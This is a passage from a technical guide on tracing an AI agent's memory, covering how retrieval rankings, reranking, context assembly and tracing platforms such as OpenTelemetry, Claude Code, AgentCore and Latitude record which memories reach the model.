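The first line doesn't show that M4 came close. A developer who compares the lines can see that M4 has replaced M1, but the cause could be a new weight, an edited record or a different way of scaling the values. If the log included the three components, the developer could see that only the weighting had changed.

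Doubling the weight of recency also leaves M1 and M2 tied at 2.1. If the search returned three records, a tie-breaking rule would decide whether the agent received M1 or M2. Without an explicit rule, a tiny rounding difference can decide this. *MGMem* (2026), a memory system designed to give repeatable results, sets a tolerance for tied scores.

### What reproducing a ranking requires

| What to record | Why it matters |
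|---|---|
| The final query at each stage | The reranker may receive different wording from the first search |
| The embedding model, its version and its settings | Another model may return different records |
| The reranker and its version | An update can change the order even if the candidates stay the same |
| The state of the index | The agent may have added, changed or deleted records since |
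| Filters | They determine which records the search can score |
| Weights and constants | They can change the order without any change to the records |
| The components of each score | Different combinations can produce the same total |
| Candidates below the cut-off | They reveal near misses |

The choice of embedding model has a large effect on which documents are retrieved and how they are ranked. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) ran 100 queries on the same 5,000 documents with three embedding models. Any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and they often ranked the shared documents differently. *Measure Before You Manage* is a good example of how much detail to record. It gives the model's name and revision, the number format, and how it divides the query's 512 tokens between the task and the agent's latest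 state. It also states that it uses no query prefix.

Keyword search results also depend on the search software. When Daftari and colleagues replaced MongoDB's text search with OpenSearch's BM25, a model-graded score on broad questions rose from 71.34 to 85.85. A log that records only "keyword search" would not show this change.

Rerankers can change through use. *MEMOIR* describes an earlier system, RMM, in which a language model marks the memories that an answer cites, and the software trains the reranker on those marks. The reranker's name alone would therefore not identify the version that ranked a particular memory.

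The meaning of a logged score may change too. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026) dates its new retrieval algorithm to April 2026. Mem0 explains in its migration guide that the `score` field used to contain cosine similarity and now combines three signals, so a chart of `score` that spans the upgrade mixes two different quantities. Mem0 advises developers who filter results by score to choose a new threshold.

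### Approximate search and changing stores

HNSW, a common type of approximate index, links each record to others nearby and searches by following those links. A record missing from the results may have scored badly, or the search may never have reached it. Building the index can also involve random choices, so a search may reach different records after the index is rebuilt.

Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that fixing the random seeds controls this randomness. Every type of index they tested then gave identical results in all five runs, and using graphics processors or four machines did not change the results. But a developer who uses a hosted memory service may not know its seeds or the order in which it added records, so saving a copy of the index is safer than relying on rebuilding it.

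Later changes to the store are harder to undo. Wang, Tallent and colleagues indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents and repeated the queries. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results remained, and they kept exactly the same order. Even a perfect index would be expected to lose about a fifth of the original results, because new documents made up a fifth of the larger collection.

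That stability depends on the scoring method. The similarity between a query and a record doesn't change when other records do, but a BM25 score can, because it depends on how rare each word is in the store. Min–max scaling, which *Generative Agents* uses, also depends on the other records:

$$x_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

*Measure Before You Manage* applies this formula to the current set of candidates. In the deployment example, scaling over M1 to M4 alone, with equal weights, gives M3 a score of 2.26 and M1 2.0. If the agent then deletes M2, which ranked last, M3 drops to 1.5 while M1 stays at 2.0, so the top two swap places.

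Logging a ranking when it is made is usually easier than reconstructing it later. Some stores keep old versions of each record, but restoring the text does not restore the index or show when each record was last retrieved.

### Reranker spans and rejected candidates

OpenInference has a span for recording reranking. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* lists attributes for the reranker's query, model name, result limit, input documents and output documents. The documents have the same four fields as in a retriever span. Arize's *RERANKER Spans* (2026) specifies that input scores come from the first search and output scores from the reranker, so a developer can compare a record's position before and after reranking.

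The full example there lists three input documents and two output documents. Comparing the lists identifies the rejected document but not the score the reranker gave it, so a reader can't tell whether it narrowly missed the cut-off or was a poor match. A team can capture that score by having the reranker return every candidate and applying the cut-off afterwards in its own code. The example also omits the input scores.

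A reranker span covers only one stage of retrieval. It has no standard attributes for the filters or the state of the index, and its query may differ from the one the first search used. *MemFit*, for example, gives its cross-encoder the user's original question. Arize's *RETRIEVER Spans* (2026) allows the first search's score to be either a similarity or a distance. A higher score means a better match only if it is a similarity, so the trace should record which type it is.

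Some reranker scores are estimates. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) reduces costs by having a language model score only some pairs of queries and memories and estimating the rest. In its tests, the model scored as few as 17.5% of pairs directly. A log that contains both kinds of score should label each one, because an estimated score is weaker evidence that a memory narrowly missed being retrieved.

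Logging rejected candidates takes space. OpenInference stores each field of each document as a separate attribute, so three returned records with all four fields need 12 attributes, but the 200 candidates in the first shortlist of *Cognis* would need 800. If each record has 500 characters, the candidates' text takes about 100 kB per search. Logging only a 36-character identifier and an eight-character score for each would take about 9 kB, not counting the attribute names. At a million searches a day, this would reduce the daily log from about 100 GB to 9 GB.

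If the text is stored, the trace also contains private memories that the answering model never received. Arize suggests shortening long documents and using the identifier to find the full text in a separate store.

Saving a score that the software has already computed adds little delay, but computing extra scores for the log can take much more computation. *The Retriever Should Remember* counts one language model call for each directly scored pair, so scoring another hundred candidates would require another hundred calls.

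A sensible compromise is to log identifiers and score components for the returned records and the next few below the cut-off, and to save the full list for a sample of searches. In the deployment example, logging one record below the cut-off is enough to reveal M4. Logging only the next few would miss a needed record that ranked 150th, so a team should save the full list when it investigates a known failure.

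### Why a score is not an explanation

M3 has a relevance of 0.8 for the query "deploy billing service to staging". Both texts concern a deployment, which may be why their embeddings are close, but the score isn't enough to establish this. Cosine similarity combines hundreds of pairs of numbers into one, and the individual numbers rarely correspond to features a person could name. A shared name or similar phrasing could also produce a score of 0.8.

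BM25 scores are easier to interpret because the software can log how much each word contributed. But the scores depend on how the software handles different forms of a word. According to Mem0, a search for "what meetings did I attend?" used to miss memories that contained "attending a meeting", until the company made its keyword search treat different verb forms as the same word. In the deployment example, "deploy" in the query matches "deployment" in M3 only if the software treats those two as the same word.

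Logging each component of a ranking score separately narrows down the cause of a mistake, but a developer may also need the data behind the components. Daftari and colleagues describe a question about what James ate for breakfast last Tuesday. The system returned the general fact that he enjoys oatmeal instead of the record that he had eggs and toast that day. A log of components could have shown that the adjustment for dates was responsible. To find the mistake in that adjustment, a developer would also need to know which date the system used. The published formula uses the date of the event, but in their error analysis, Daftari and colleagues attribute the mistake to the date on which the system stored the record.

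The formulas published in *Cognis* may also give a memory's date more influence than its match in meaning and keywords. They multiply the fused score for meaning and keywords by 0.6 and the date score by 0.4, then add the results. With a constant of 10, the fused score can't exceed 1/11, so it contributes at most 0.055, while the date score contributes between 0.04 and 0.4. The date will usually contribute more unless the software rescales the fused score first, a step the formulas don't include. The weights alone give the opposite impression, which is a good reason to log the weighted contributions too.

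*MGMem* comes closer to recording a reason. It matches names in the query to entries in a graph and labels each match as exact, as a similar entry connected to the query's subject, or as similar in meaning only. *Hindsight is 20/20* can retrieve a record unlike the query if a chain of links connects it to one that resembles the query. A trace that keeps the label or the chain shows how a record became a candidate. But the label for a match based on meaning still depends on cosine similarity. To test whether a particular phrase made the difference, a developer can remove it, recompute the embedding and see how far the score falls.

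## Recording which memories reached the model's context

After a search returns records, the agent software still has to turn them into text for the model. A `search_memory` span ends before that step. The span in the deployment example lists M3, M1 and M4, and it would list the same three even if the software then discarded them all.

### What happens to a record after the search

Context assembly can change the returned records in several ways:

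| Change | Possible effect in the deployment example |
|---|---|
| Drop | The software leaves out M4 because it is too long |
| Shorten | The software keeps the start of M4 and cuts the line with the new address |
| Merge | M1 and M3 become a single note about deployments |
| Summarise | A model rewrites all three records as two sentences |
| Reorder | M1 comes before M3, although the search ranked M3 first |
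| Duplicate | M1 appears twice because two searches returned it |

A list of the inserted records is enough to show whether any were dropped, reordered or duplicated. Merging and summarising are harder to trace because they change the wording, and they may not preserve a record's meaning.

Suppose that, after the failed deployment, the team adds a summariser, an extra model call that condenses the returned records so that all three fit:

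```
returned records
    M3    The last deployment failed because an access token had expired.
    M1    Do a dry run before every deployment.
    M4    The staging database has moved to a new address. [migration notice]

summary placed in the context
    Check the access token, because an expired one stopped the last
    deployment. The staging database is now at db2.staging.example.
```

The new address now reaches the model, but the instruction to do a dry run doesn't, so the agent checks the token and deploys straight away. The `search_memory` span is unchanged, with M1 in second place, so a developer who reads only that span may conclude that the model received the instruction and didn't follow it.

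The summariser is also a model call, so it can have its own span. If that span records the call's input and output, the developer will find M1 in the input and no mention of a dry run in the output. This works only if someone has instrumented the summariser as well as the main model.

Compaction can also remove memories from the context. When a conversation approaches the context's maximum size, the software replaces older messages with a summary. A memory that entered the context intact can therefore disappear many steps later without any memory operation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the log event for each model request includes the part of the program that made it. Anthropic lists `compact` as a possible value, so developers can find the steps where earlier memories may have been lost.

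### Checking the recorded request

The best evidence of what the model received is the request itself. If content capture is on, the span for a model call holds the request in `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.input.messages`. Memories that a framework adds to its system message may be in either attribute, so a developer has to search both. OpenTelemetry reserves `gen_ai.system_instructions` for instructions that the software sends separately from the conversation, and some model providers' interfaces don't separate them. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, for instance, the system message is the first item in the message list.

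OpenTelemetry requires the messages to be in the order the software sent them, and each message has one or more parts. A developer who finds a memory there can therefore give its position, such as the second part of the fifth message.

However, the recorded request may differ from the real one, because instrumentation can let users filter or shorten messages. The instrumentation may also store the whole message list as a single string of JSON, a text format in which line breaks and quotation marks inside text are written as escape codes. A search for a memory that contains either will fail unless the developer decodes the string first.

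Hooks can cause another mismatch. A hook is a team-supplied function that the instrumentation runs before it records the content. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the hook can modify the messages, and the instrumentation should record the modified version. If a team uses a hook to replace customers' names with placeholders, a memory such as "Maria Lopez approves billing changes" won't match anything in the trace, even though the model received it word for word.

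Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to Claude Code's logs and traces, describes a variable called `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` that logs the full request to the model, including the entire conversation so far. By default the logged copy stops at 60 KB, about 15,000 tokens of English text, and many agent runs are longer than that. Claude Code can instead write complete copies to disk and put only a pointer in the log. Both options expose everything that Claude Code's other content settings would reveal, so the variable suits a debugging session better than permanent use.

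### Matching records to the prompt

The simplest method is to search the request for each record's text. This works well when the software inserts records unchanged. If it shortens a record, the developer can search for individual sentences instead. Short records can match by accident. For example, a memory that consists of the word "staging" will match a user's message asking to deploy to staging, even if the software didn't insert the memory.

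A second method compares fingerprints, which avoids storing the text. The software computes a fingerprint for each record and each message part, then looks for matches. This works only when the record fills the whole part, because even an added bullet point changes the fingerprint. Fingerprints can still reveal what a store contains, since someone who suspects that it includes "The user likes short answers" can compute the fingerprint of that sentence and check for it. Using a secret key to compute the fingerprints prevents this.

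The third method is to carry record identifiers through context assembly. The software keeps a list of identifiers separate from the prompt and updates it whenever it drops, moves or combines records. This list handles reordering and duplicates, and it doesn't depend on the records' wording. Some developers put the identifiers into the prompt itself, for example by writing `[M1]` before a record's text. These labels remain visible in the recorded request, but they use tokens and may affect the model's answer.

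All three methods have trouble with the summary in the deployment example:

| Record | What the summary contains | Search for the full text | Fingerprint | Carried identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | The fact, reworded | No match | No match | Listed |
| M1 | Nothing | No match | No match | Listed |
| M4 | The new address only | No match | No match | Listed |

The first two methods indicate that the model received none of the records, while the third indicates that it received all of them. The carried identifiers correctly show which records went into the summariser, but a developer who treats them as a list of what the summary contains will wrongly count M1 as present.

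The developer can search the summary for details that usually survive rewording, such as addresses, dates and ticket numbers. This would find M4's address, but M1 contains no such detail, so the developer has to compare meanings, for example by asking another model a specific question about the summary, such as "Does this text tell the agent to do a dry run before deploying?" A long record needs one question for each fact that matters, since a summary may keep the new address and lose the date of the move. The second model can also be wrong, so the trace should label its answers as judgements and keep them separate from exact matches.

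Embedding similarity is a weaker check. The summary and M1 both concern deployments, so their embeddings might be fairly close even though the summary omits the instruction.

A team can avoid part of the problem by not summarising instructions. If the software inserts M1 word for word and summarises only M3 and M4, a text search can confirm that the rule reached the model.

### Whether a standard links a record to its position

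Before OpenTelemetry moved its conventions, they had no attribute connecting a memory record to a place in the prompt. Retrieved documents had identifiers and scores, and messages had roles and parts, but the two lists shared no field. Latitude's documented memory attributes don't include a position either. Wang mentions memory operations in the newer conventions but doesn't mention such a link. A team should check the current repository before inventing its own attribute.

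When the search runs as a tool, the closest thing to a link is the tool-call identifier, which also appears in the message part containing the result. A developer can use it to find where the search result entered the conversation. But the identifier covers the whole result, so the identifiers still match if the software removes M1 before adding the result to the conversation.

A team could add record identifiers to the message parts in its traces, although support for this is uncertain. OpenTelemetry's Python library has a `GenericPart` type for non-standard parts, but the project plans to remove it. Microsoft's dashboard code, *Model\GenAI\GenAIMessages.cs*, has a class of the same name that accepts extra properties, but other platforms may ignore them. Putting the identifiers in a custom attribute on the model-call span is simpler because it doesn't change the standard message format.

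### Memory that a search span misses

Some memories reach the model without a memory search, and others outlast the search that found them.

| How the memory reaches the model | Span that can show it |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a file with a general tool | The tool span, which doesn't mark the file as memory |
| The software loads an instruction file on every run | Only the model-call span, if it includes content |
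| Notes stay in the conversation | The model call that wrote them and each later call that includes them |
| The provider adds memory on its own servers | None on the developer's side, unless the provider reports what it added |

**Files.** With default settings, a Claude Code trace shows that the agent used its `Read` tool but not what it read. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds the tool's input, which would include the file's path. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` as well adds the text, in a `tool.output` event attached to the tool span. According to Anthropic, the event is missing if the call fails, the file is an image or a PDF, or the agent re-reads a file that hasn't changed. Claude Code cuts long text at 60 KB by default, but the event then records the original length, so a developer can tell when text is missing.

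A shell command is harder to interpret. An agent may search a whole folder of notes with one command, and the output then mixes lines from several files. The span names the shell tool, so a developer has to work out from the command or the output which notes reached the model's context.

Latitude's *Memory tracing* treats a `memory/` folder as a memory store and suggests using each file's path as its record identifier. A team can wrap its file-reading function so that any read from that folder also emits a `search_memory` span. If the team can't change the code that reads the file, it can emit the span afterwards. The guide also includes optional score and metadata fields for each entry in `gen_ai.memory.records`, though Latitude's description of its Memory page omits them. The metadata field would be a good place for the file's fingerprint.

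**Instruction files.** Many coding agents load a file of project rules at the start of every run. They do this without a search and may read the file before tracing begins. The rules appear in the system prompt or in a message, depending on the agent.

Claude Code can log its complete system prompt in a separate event if detailed beta tracing and prompt recording are both enabled. It logs a particular system prompt the first time a session sends it and again after compaction, so if there is no event at step 40, the rules logged at step 1 may still be in the prompt. Detailed tracing also adds attributes such as `new_context` and `system_reminders`, which are worth searching too. Anthropic advises against using detailed tracing in production and doesn't guarantee that the content attributes will stay the same.

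An agent may write a note in one reply, such as "The token check passed, next update the configuration", and rely on it ten steps later. The note is in the conversation history, not in a memory store. Latitude doesn't count conversation history as memory because its ordinary tracing already captures it. If the agent saves a summary containing the note and loads it in a new session, Latitude does count it as memory, because it now persists between interactions. Whether the note appears on a memory dashboard therefore depends on whether the software saves it for later sessions.

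An agent may copy a remembered fact into the instructions for a subagent, which then has the memory in its context without having searched for it. Claude Code places the subagent's spans under the span for the tool call that started it, so a developer can follow the fact back to the main agent's prompt.

**Memory on the provider's servers.** Some providers store conversations on their own servers. OpenTelemetry's examples include Amazon Bedrock agent sessions and OpenAI Assistant threads. With services like these, as with Anthropic's message threads, a request may contain only the newest message, so even an exact copy of the request would not include the model's full context. A shared conversation identifier can help the developer assemble the missing messages from earlier traces, but the developer can't use it to find out what the provider shortened or added.

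A developer can use token counts to detect that text is missing from the recorded request. Suppose the recorded request, including the tool descriptions, comes to 1,200 tokens, and the provider reports 4,700 input tokens. About 3,500 tokens, less a small allowance for formatting, came from text that wasn't recorded. The count can't identify that text, which may be old conversation rather than memory. Both totals must also cover the same tokens. OpenTelemetry's input count should include tokens that the provider reads from a cache, but the count on Claude Code's request events excludes them, so the developer has to add them back.

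Claude Code also links its model-request spans to Anthropic's server-side trace when it connects directly to Anthropic. That link could in principle lead to a record of what happened on the server, but only for someone with access to both traces.

### Memories that stay in the context

Because the software usually resends the whole conversation with every call, one retrieval can affect many steps. If each call to the main model counts as one step, a search result that enters the conversation just before step 3 and stays through step 15 reaches the model 13 times. The trace would still contain only one search span, and Latitude's list of reads for that record would contain one entry, which counts the returned tokens once.

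Which memories are in the model's context depends on how the software inserts them. Some agents add each search result to the conversation, where it remains until compaction. Others rebuild a block of memories before every call, so a record disappears when a new search doesn't return it. Two agents with these different designs can therefore log identical search spans at step 3 but have different contexts by step 15.

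A copy in the context can also become outdated. Suppose the agent retrieves the database address from M4 at step 3 and another process updates M4 at step 8. At step 15, the model still has the old address in its context. A developer who looks up M4 in the store will find the new address and may wrongly blame the model for using a different one. If the agent searches again at step 10, both versions may be in the context at once.

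A trace can also be confusing when the model re-reads a file. In Claude Code, a repeated `Read` of an unchanged file doesn't return the file's text, so the model has to rely on the earlier copy. If compaction has removed that copy, the trace will show a recent read of a file whose text is no longer in the context.

### A per-step inventory

The most direct solution is to record, for every model call, which memories are in the context. After the summariser has removed M1, the inventory for step 15 might look like this:

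```
step 15
present
    M3                 reworded    system message    since step 3    search
    M4                 partial     system message    since step 3    search
    team-rules.md      whole       system message    since step 1    loaded at start
    memory/tokens.md   whole       message 9         since step 6    file read
lost
    M1                 removed by summariser at step 3
```

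Each entry should also include a fingerprint of the memory's text as retrieved, to expose outdated copies, and the method used to establish that the memory was present. A second model classified M3 as present, while `team-rules.md` was an exact match. The "lost" list is optional, but it distinguishes memories that no search returned from those that disappeared during assembly. If an agent uses subagents, each subagent needs its own inventory.

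At each step, most messages are the same as in the previous call, so the software can reuse their entries and search only new or changed messages. A judgement about a summary also remains valid until the summary changes.

OpenTelemetry's content hook is a convenient place to match memories against the model's messages, because it receives the full messages and the span even when content capture is off. A team can do the matching inside the running program and write only identifiers and fingerprints to the span. Not all instrumentation supports the hook, and the hook doesn't receive text that a provider adds later.

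The size of the inventory is easy to estimate. Assume a run of 100 steps that starts with five always-loaded records and searches memory every fifth step, beginning with the first. Each search adds three new records, and nothing leaves the context. The number of records present grows from 8 to 65, with an average of 36.5. If an entry takes 120 bytes, the inventories for the whole run take

$$100 \times 36.5 \times 120 \approx 438{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

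or about 440 kB. The largest single inventory is 7.8 kB. That is well below the 64 KB limit on attribute values that Anthropic mentions for some tracing platforms.

Saving 100 requests in full would take about 24 MB, or 55 times as much space as the inventories, if the context grows steadily from 10,000 to 110,000 tokens and each token takes about four bytes.

A team can reduce the inventory further by logging only changes. In the same run, 65 memories enter the context and none leave, which takes about 8 kB to record. But a single lost entry would make the reconstructed inventory wrong for every later step, and a developer would have to replay the changes from the start to see what was present at step 15. Writing a complete inventory every ten steps, and after each compaction, limits both problems and adds little to the log.

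## How tracing platforms collect, store and display memory operations

A span starts inside the running agent and passes through several programs before a developer can read it. Any of them can shorten it, change it or drop it. The `search_memory` span from the deployment example might take this route:

```
agent program       instrumentation creates the span; an exporter sends it
collector           gathers spans from several programs, filters and forwards them
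tracing platform    converts attribute names and stores the span
screen              groups spans by trace identifier and draws the tree
```

### From the agent to the platform

The exporter is a component of the agent program that converts finished spans to a standard format and sends them on. It usually sends them in batches so that the agent doesn't have to wait. If the program crashes, the unsent batch is lost, and it may contain the last memory search before the crash. The collector is a separate program that lets a team set its redaction and sampling rules in one place instead of in every agent, though small projects often do without one.

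The AWS guide *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* describes the setup for a Python agent. The developer installs AWS's package of OpenTelemetry libraries and starts the agent with `opentelemetry-instrument python my_agent.py`, which loads those libraries automatically. If the agent runs outside AWS's agent service, the developer also sets environment variables for the exporter and the destination. An agent can keep answering users while its spans go to the wrong place, so a team may not notice the error until it needs a trace.

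Automatic instrumentation that wraps the functions of frameworks it recognises can miss a team's own tools. Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* gives the example of a program that calls OpenAI directly. The instrumentation records the model's request for a tool but not the tool's execution, which happens in the developer's code. If the tool is a memory search, the trace includes the model's search request. With content capture on, the results also appear in the input of the next model call. But without a search span, the trace doesn't include how long the search took or the results' scores.

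A user in the forum thread *Troubleshooting Phoenix Tracer for Langchain Retriever Spans* had a similar problem. The application called `similarity_search()` directly on its vector store instead of going through LangChain's retriever class, which normally makes that call. Tracing detected the prompt template, the model call and the output parser, but the search lacked the type that marks it as a retrieval.

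Developers can fill these gaps with manual instrumentation, writing a few lines of code that open a span, set its attributes and close it. Arize also describes a hybrid approach, with automatic spans for the model calls and a manual span around the function that searches the memory store. This is probably the right approach for most agents with custom memory.

### When the trace identifier goes missing

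The trace identifier that joins the memory store's spans to the agent's can get lost in a queue, in a background worker, or in a proxy that strips unfamiliar headers. According to AWS, OpenTelemetry generates a new trace identifier when the caller doesn't supply one. The store then starts a trace of its own:

```
trace 6a62...
    handle deployment request
        search memory              3 records returned
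        call model

trace 91fe...
    search operation in the store  no parent
```

Neither trace contains an error. A developer who opens the first one sees a search with nothing beneath it and may conclude that the store emits no spans.

A shared session identifier can help match the two traces, and AWS has a separate header for it. For agents hosted elsewhere, the identifier travels in OpenTelemetry's baggage, a set of named values that accompanies a request. If the store's span has no session identifier, the developer can match the traces only by time and store name. That may be enough for a test system with little traffic, but a busy agent can run dozens of searches in the same second.

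A team can check for this problem by counting the store's spans that have no parent. Every search normally has a caller, so a sudden rise in the count suggests that part of the system has stopped passing the identifier on.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory

AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its Memory component stores conversation events and extracts longer-lasting memory records from them. AWS runs the store, so AWS's software emits the spans, and they contain only what AWS has chosen to include. AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data* lists six operations:

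| Operation | Attributes on its span |
|---|---|
| `CreateEvent`, `GetEvent`, `ListEvents`, `DeleteEvent` | `memory.id`, `session.id`, `event.id`, `actor.id`, `throttled`, `error`, `fault` |
| `RetrieveMemoryRecords`, `ListMemoryRecords` | `memory.id`, `namespace`, `throttled`, `error`, `fault` |

AWS uses "memory" here to mean a whole memory store, so `memory.id` identifies the store rather than a record in it. A namespace is a section of the store.

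The `RetrieveMemoryRecords` span does not include the query, the number of results, or the returned records' identifiers and scores. If AgentCore held the records in the deployment example, its span would look the same whether the search had returned M3, M1 and M4 or nothing. AWS introduces these spans as a way to trace the relationship between events and the memories they generate or access, but for reads, the namespace is the most specific attribute listed.

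The span is still useful for diagnosing operational faults. If AWS throttles a search, rejecting it because too many requests have arrived, the agent may continue without any memories and give a poor answer. The `throttled` attribute would show the cause. The span's timing also shows how much of the delay in a slow reply came from AWS's store.

To find out which records a retrieval returned, a team has to add its own span where the agent's code receives AWS's reply, and copy the record identifiers into it. The span should also include the session identifier, because `RetrieveMemoryRecords` spans don't have one, while `CreateEvent` spans do. Without it, a retrieval that loses its trace identifier is harder to match than a write.

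AgentCore also logs how it forms memories. Extraction logs cover the step that finds possible memories in a conversation, and consolidation logs cover the step that combines them with existing records. Extraction logs have a field for the event's identifier and show how many memories were extracted. Consolidation logs show whether additions and updates succeeded. Neither has a listed field for the resulting record's identifier, so a developer may be able to tell that a message produced two memories but not which two.

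AWS provides memory metrics such as latency and error counts by default, but memory spans and logs must be enabled, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*. A team has to turn on Transaction Search once for its AWS account, then turn on tracing for each memory store. It must also choose a destination for each store's logs, because AWS creates one automatically for agents but not for memory.

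Kazulkin, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, tested these settings and found that tracing was off for every new store. Once it was on, memory operations appeared inside the agent's trace. One `CreateEvent` span was red, and the log showed that the text had exceeded a limit of 9,000. The agent had been talking to users without saving those events, which is why the metrics had shown no `CreateEvent` operations for long-term memory. Kazulkin also set up log delivery for two stores, but no logs had arrived after several days. Kazulkin acknowledges that a setup mistake may have been the cause, so a team should check that its own logs arrive before relying on them.

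AWS's documentation is inconsistent about where to view the results. Its table of default data excludes memory from CloudWatch's generative AI pages, but *Memory*, an AWS guide to the CloudWatch console, describes views of each store, its sessions and the traces that used it. Kazulkin's test supports the guide, at least for traces.

In July 2026, AWS changed where it stores agents' spans. Jinno (2026) tested the change in *I tried out the new feature*. Spans used to go to `aws/spans`, a log group shared by the whole account, while each agent's other logs went to its own group. Agents created on or after 20 July send their spans to the same group as their other logs. To get the same behavior, owners of older agents have to set `UNIFIED_TRACES_DESTINATION_ENABLED` to `true` and update AWS's tracing package.

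The new arrangement makes searching easier. With one query on the trace identifier, Jinno found 10 spans, 22 structured log entries and 13 lines of program output for a single question to the agent. The arrangement also lets a company give each team access only to its own agent's prompts. However, Jinno's agent had no memory store, so the test didn't show where AgentCore Memory's own spans now go. If they seem to be missing from an agent's log group, they may be in `aws/spans`.

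### Latitude's version history

With Latitude, by contrast, the agent's instrumentation sends spans that contain the text of the records. Shortly after a trace finishes, Latitude uses these spans to build a history of the memory store. Each write adds a version with the record's full new text. Latitude orders versions by when their spans ended and treats the last one as current.

A developer can browse the store like a code repository, with records in folders. Three lists appear below the selected record. **Changes** shows each write with the number of tokens it added or removed, the associated user, and a link to the span and session where it occurred. Clicking an entry opens a comparison with the previous version, with the changed words highlighted. **Reads** shows each retrieval of the record with the query that found it, the tokens returned and the user. **Users** totals each person's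 reads and writes.

Suppose M4 contains the wrong database address. The developer opens its history, finds the change that introduced the address, and follows the link to the conversation. The history also covers stores that don't keep old versions. In the deployment example, this would let the developer see M4's earlier text even if the agent had since rewritten it.

The quality of the history depends on the instrumentation:

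| What the span lacks | What Latitude shows |
|---|---|
| Store identifier | The activity, under a store labelled "(unattributed)", with nothing to browse |
| Record text | That a change happened, with "Content not captured" in place of the text |
| Identifiers on search results | The reads, grouped together instead of listed under their records |

Latitude builds a memory's history from spans, not from the store, so the history can be wrong even when the set of attributes is complete. If an administrator corrects M4 directly in the database, no span records the change and Latitude keeps showing the old address. A span can also contain text that the store never accepted. Latitude's example code adds the new text to the span before calling the function that updates the memory, so the text stays in the span even if that call fails. A team can avoid this by adding the text only after the store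 confirms the write.

Two writes at nearly the same time can also end up in the wrong order. Imagine that one process changes M4's address to db2 and another changes it to db3:

| Write | Store saves it at | Span ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Address becomes db2 | 10:00:00.20 | 10:00:00.50 |
| Address becomes db3 | 10:00:00.30 | 10:00:00.40 |

The store now contains db3, but the span for db2 ended last, so Latitude would show db2 as the current version. Regularly comparing the store with what Latitude shows would catch this error, along with any missing writes.

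Latitude's session summary also omits some activity. It compares each record's text before and after the session, so if an agent writes a false fact and corrects it before the session ends, the summary may show no change. The false version remains in the record's history.

### How other platforms classify memory

Most tracing platforms assign each span a category, which determines its icon, its layout on the screen and the filters that find it. Of four widely used platforms, only MLflow, an open-source tool for developing machine learning systems, has a category for memory.

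| Platform | Built-in categories | Memory category | Closest fit for a memory search | Closest fit for a memory write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | 7 | None | `retriever` or `tool` | `tool` |
| Langfuse | 10 | None | `retriever` or `tool` | `tool` |
| Phoenix | 11 | None | `RETRIEVER` or `TOOL` | `TOOL` |
| MLflow | 10 | `MEMORY` | `MEMORY` or `RETRIEVER` | `MEMORY` |

The counts come from the platforms' documentation: LangChain's *Run (span) data format* for LangSmith, Langfuse's *Observation Types*, Arize's list of span kinds for Phoenix, and MLflow's *Spans*. The two columns on the right are interpretations of the definitions, since three of the four platforms give no rule for memory operations.

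Langfuse comes closest to separating memory reads from writes. It defines a retriever as a step that looks something up without changing state. A memory search fits that definition unless it also updates the record, as in *Generative Agents*, where each retrieval resets a memory's recency. A memory write doesn't fit, so a developer who filters for retrievers will find an agent's reads but not its writes, which are grouped with other tool calls such as weather lookups and file edits.

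LangSmith's retrieval layout requires a specific return format as well as the category. According to LangChain's *Log retriever traces*, the function must return a list in which each item has its text, the type `"Document"` and a set of metadata. Identifiers and scores have no fields of their own, so a team must put them in the metadata. If the team skips these steps, LangSmith still stores the results but displays them as ordinary output.

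MLflow describes its `MEMORY` span type as covering operations such as saving context to a long-term store. It defines a format for the results of `RETRIEVER` spans, which its interface and evaluation tools can use, but not for the results of `MEMORY` spans. A developer who labels a search `MEMORY` can filter for it but may lose the document display. Nesting a `RETRIEVER` span inside a `MEMORY` span can provide both. The `RETRIEVER` format makes each result's identifier optional, so a team that wants to count reads should always include it.

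Tracing platforms may not show OpenTelemetry's memory spans as memory operations. Arize notes that spans with `gen_ai.*` attributes reach Phoenix but don't get the same display as OpenInference spans. But Arize says its commercial platform, AX, adds the matching OpenInference attributes when a span arrives and keeps the originals. AX sets the span's category from the operation name and leaves it blank if it doesn't recognise the name. Sending one `search_memory` span is a quick way to check whether AX gives it a category.

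The missing category is a small inconvenience for occasional debugging, because developers can filter by a consistent span name such as `search_memory` instead. It matters more when they need a record's full history. LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix and MLflow organise their data by run, while Latitude also organises it by record. To list every read of M4 on one of the first four, a developer would have to search the stored results for its identifier.

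### Statistics across many runs

Once a platform has stored many searches, a team can examine the memory store as a whole. A basic measure is the share of the store that any search has retrieved during a period:

$$C = \frac{|(R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n) \cap S|}{|S|}$$

$S$ is the set of records in the store at the end of the period, $R_i$ is the set of records that search $i$ returned, and $n$ is the number of searches. The union counts each record once, even if several searches returned it. The intersection excludes records that the agent has since deleted.

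Suppose the deployment agent runs three searches. The first returns M3, M1 and M4; the second returns M3, M1 and M2; and the third returns M3, M4 and M1. Together they return four of the six records, so $C$ is 4/6, or 67%. M1 and M3 each have three reads, M4 has two and M2 has one. The two records about another project have none.

Search spans provide the $R_i$ but not $S$, the list of records. A team has to get that list from the store itself, because the measure is meant to reveal records that no search returned, and these may not appear in any trace.

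A record without reads may still be useful. It may be new, or needed only rarely, like instructions for restoring a lost database. The agent may also load it on every run without a search. The two records in the example have no reads because a filter excluded them, and a search for the other project might return both. It therefore makes sense to calculate $C$ separately for each project or user and to leave out records younger than the period.

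A high number of reads can also indicate a problem. A vague note that appears in almost every result pushes out more specific records. Reviewing the queries that returned it helps distinguish a useful rule from a note that is retrieved too often.

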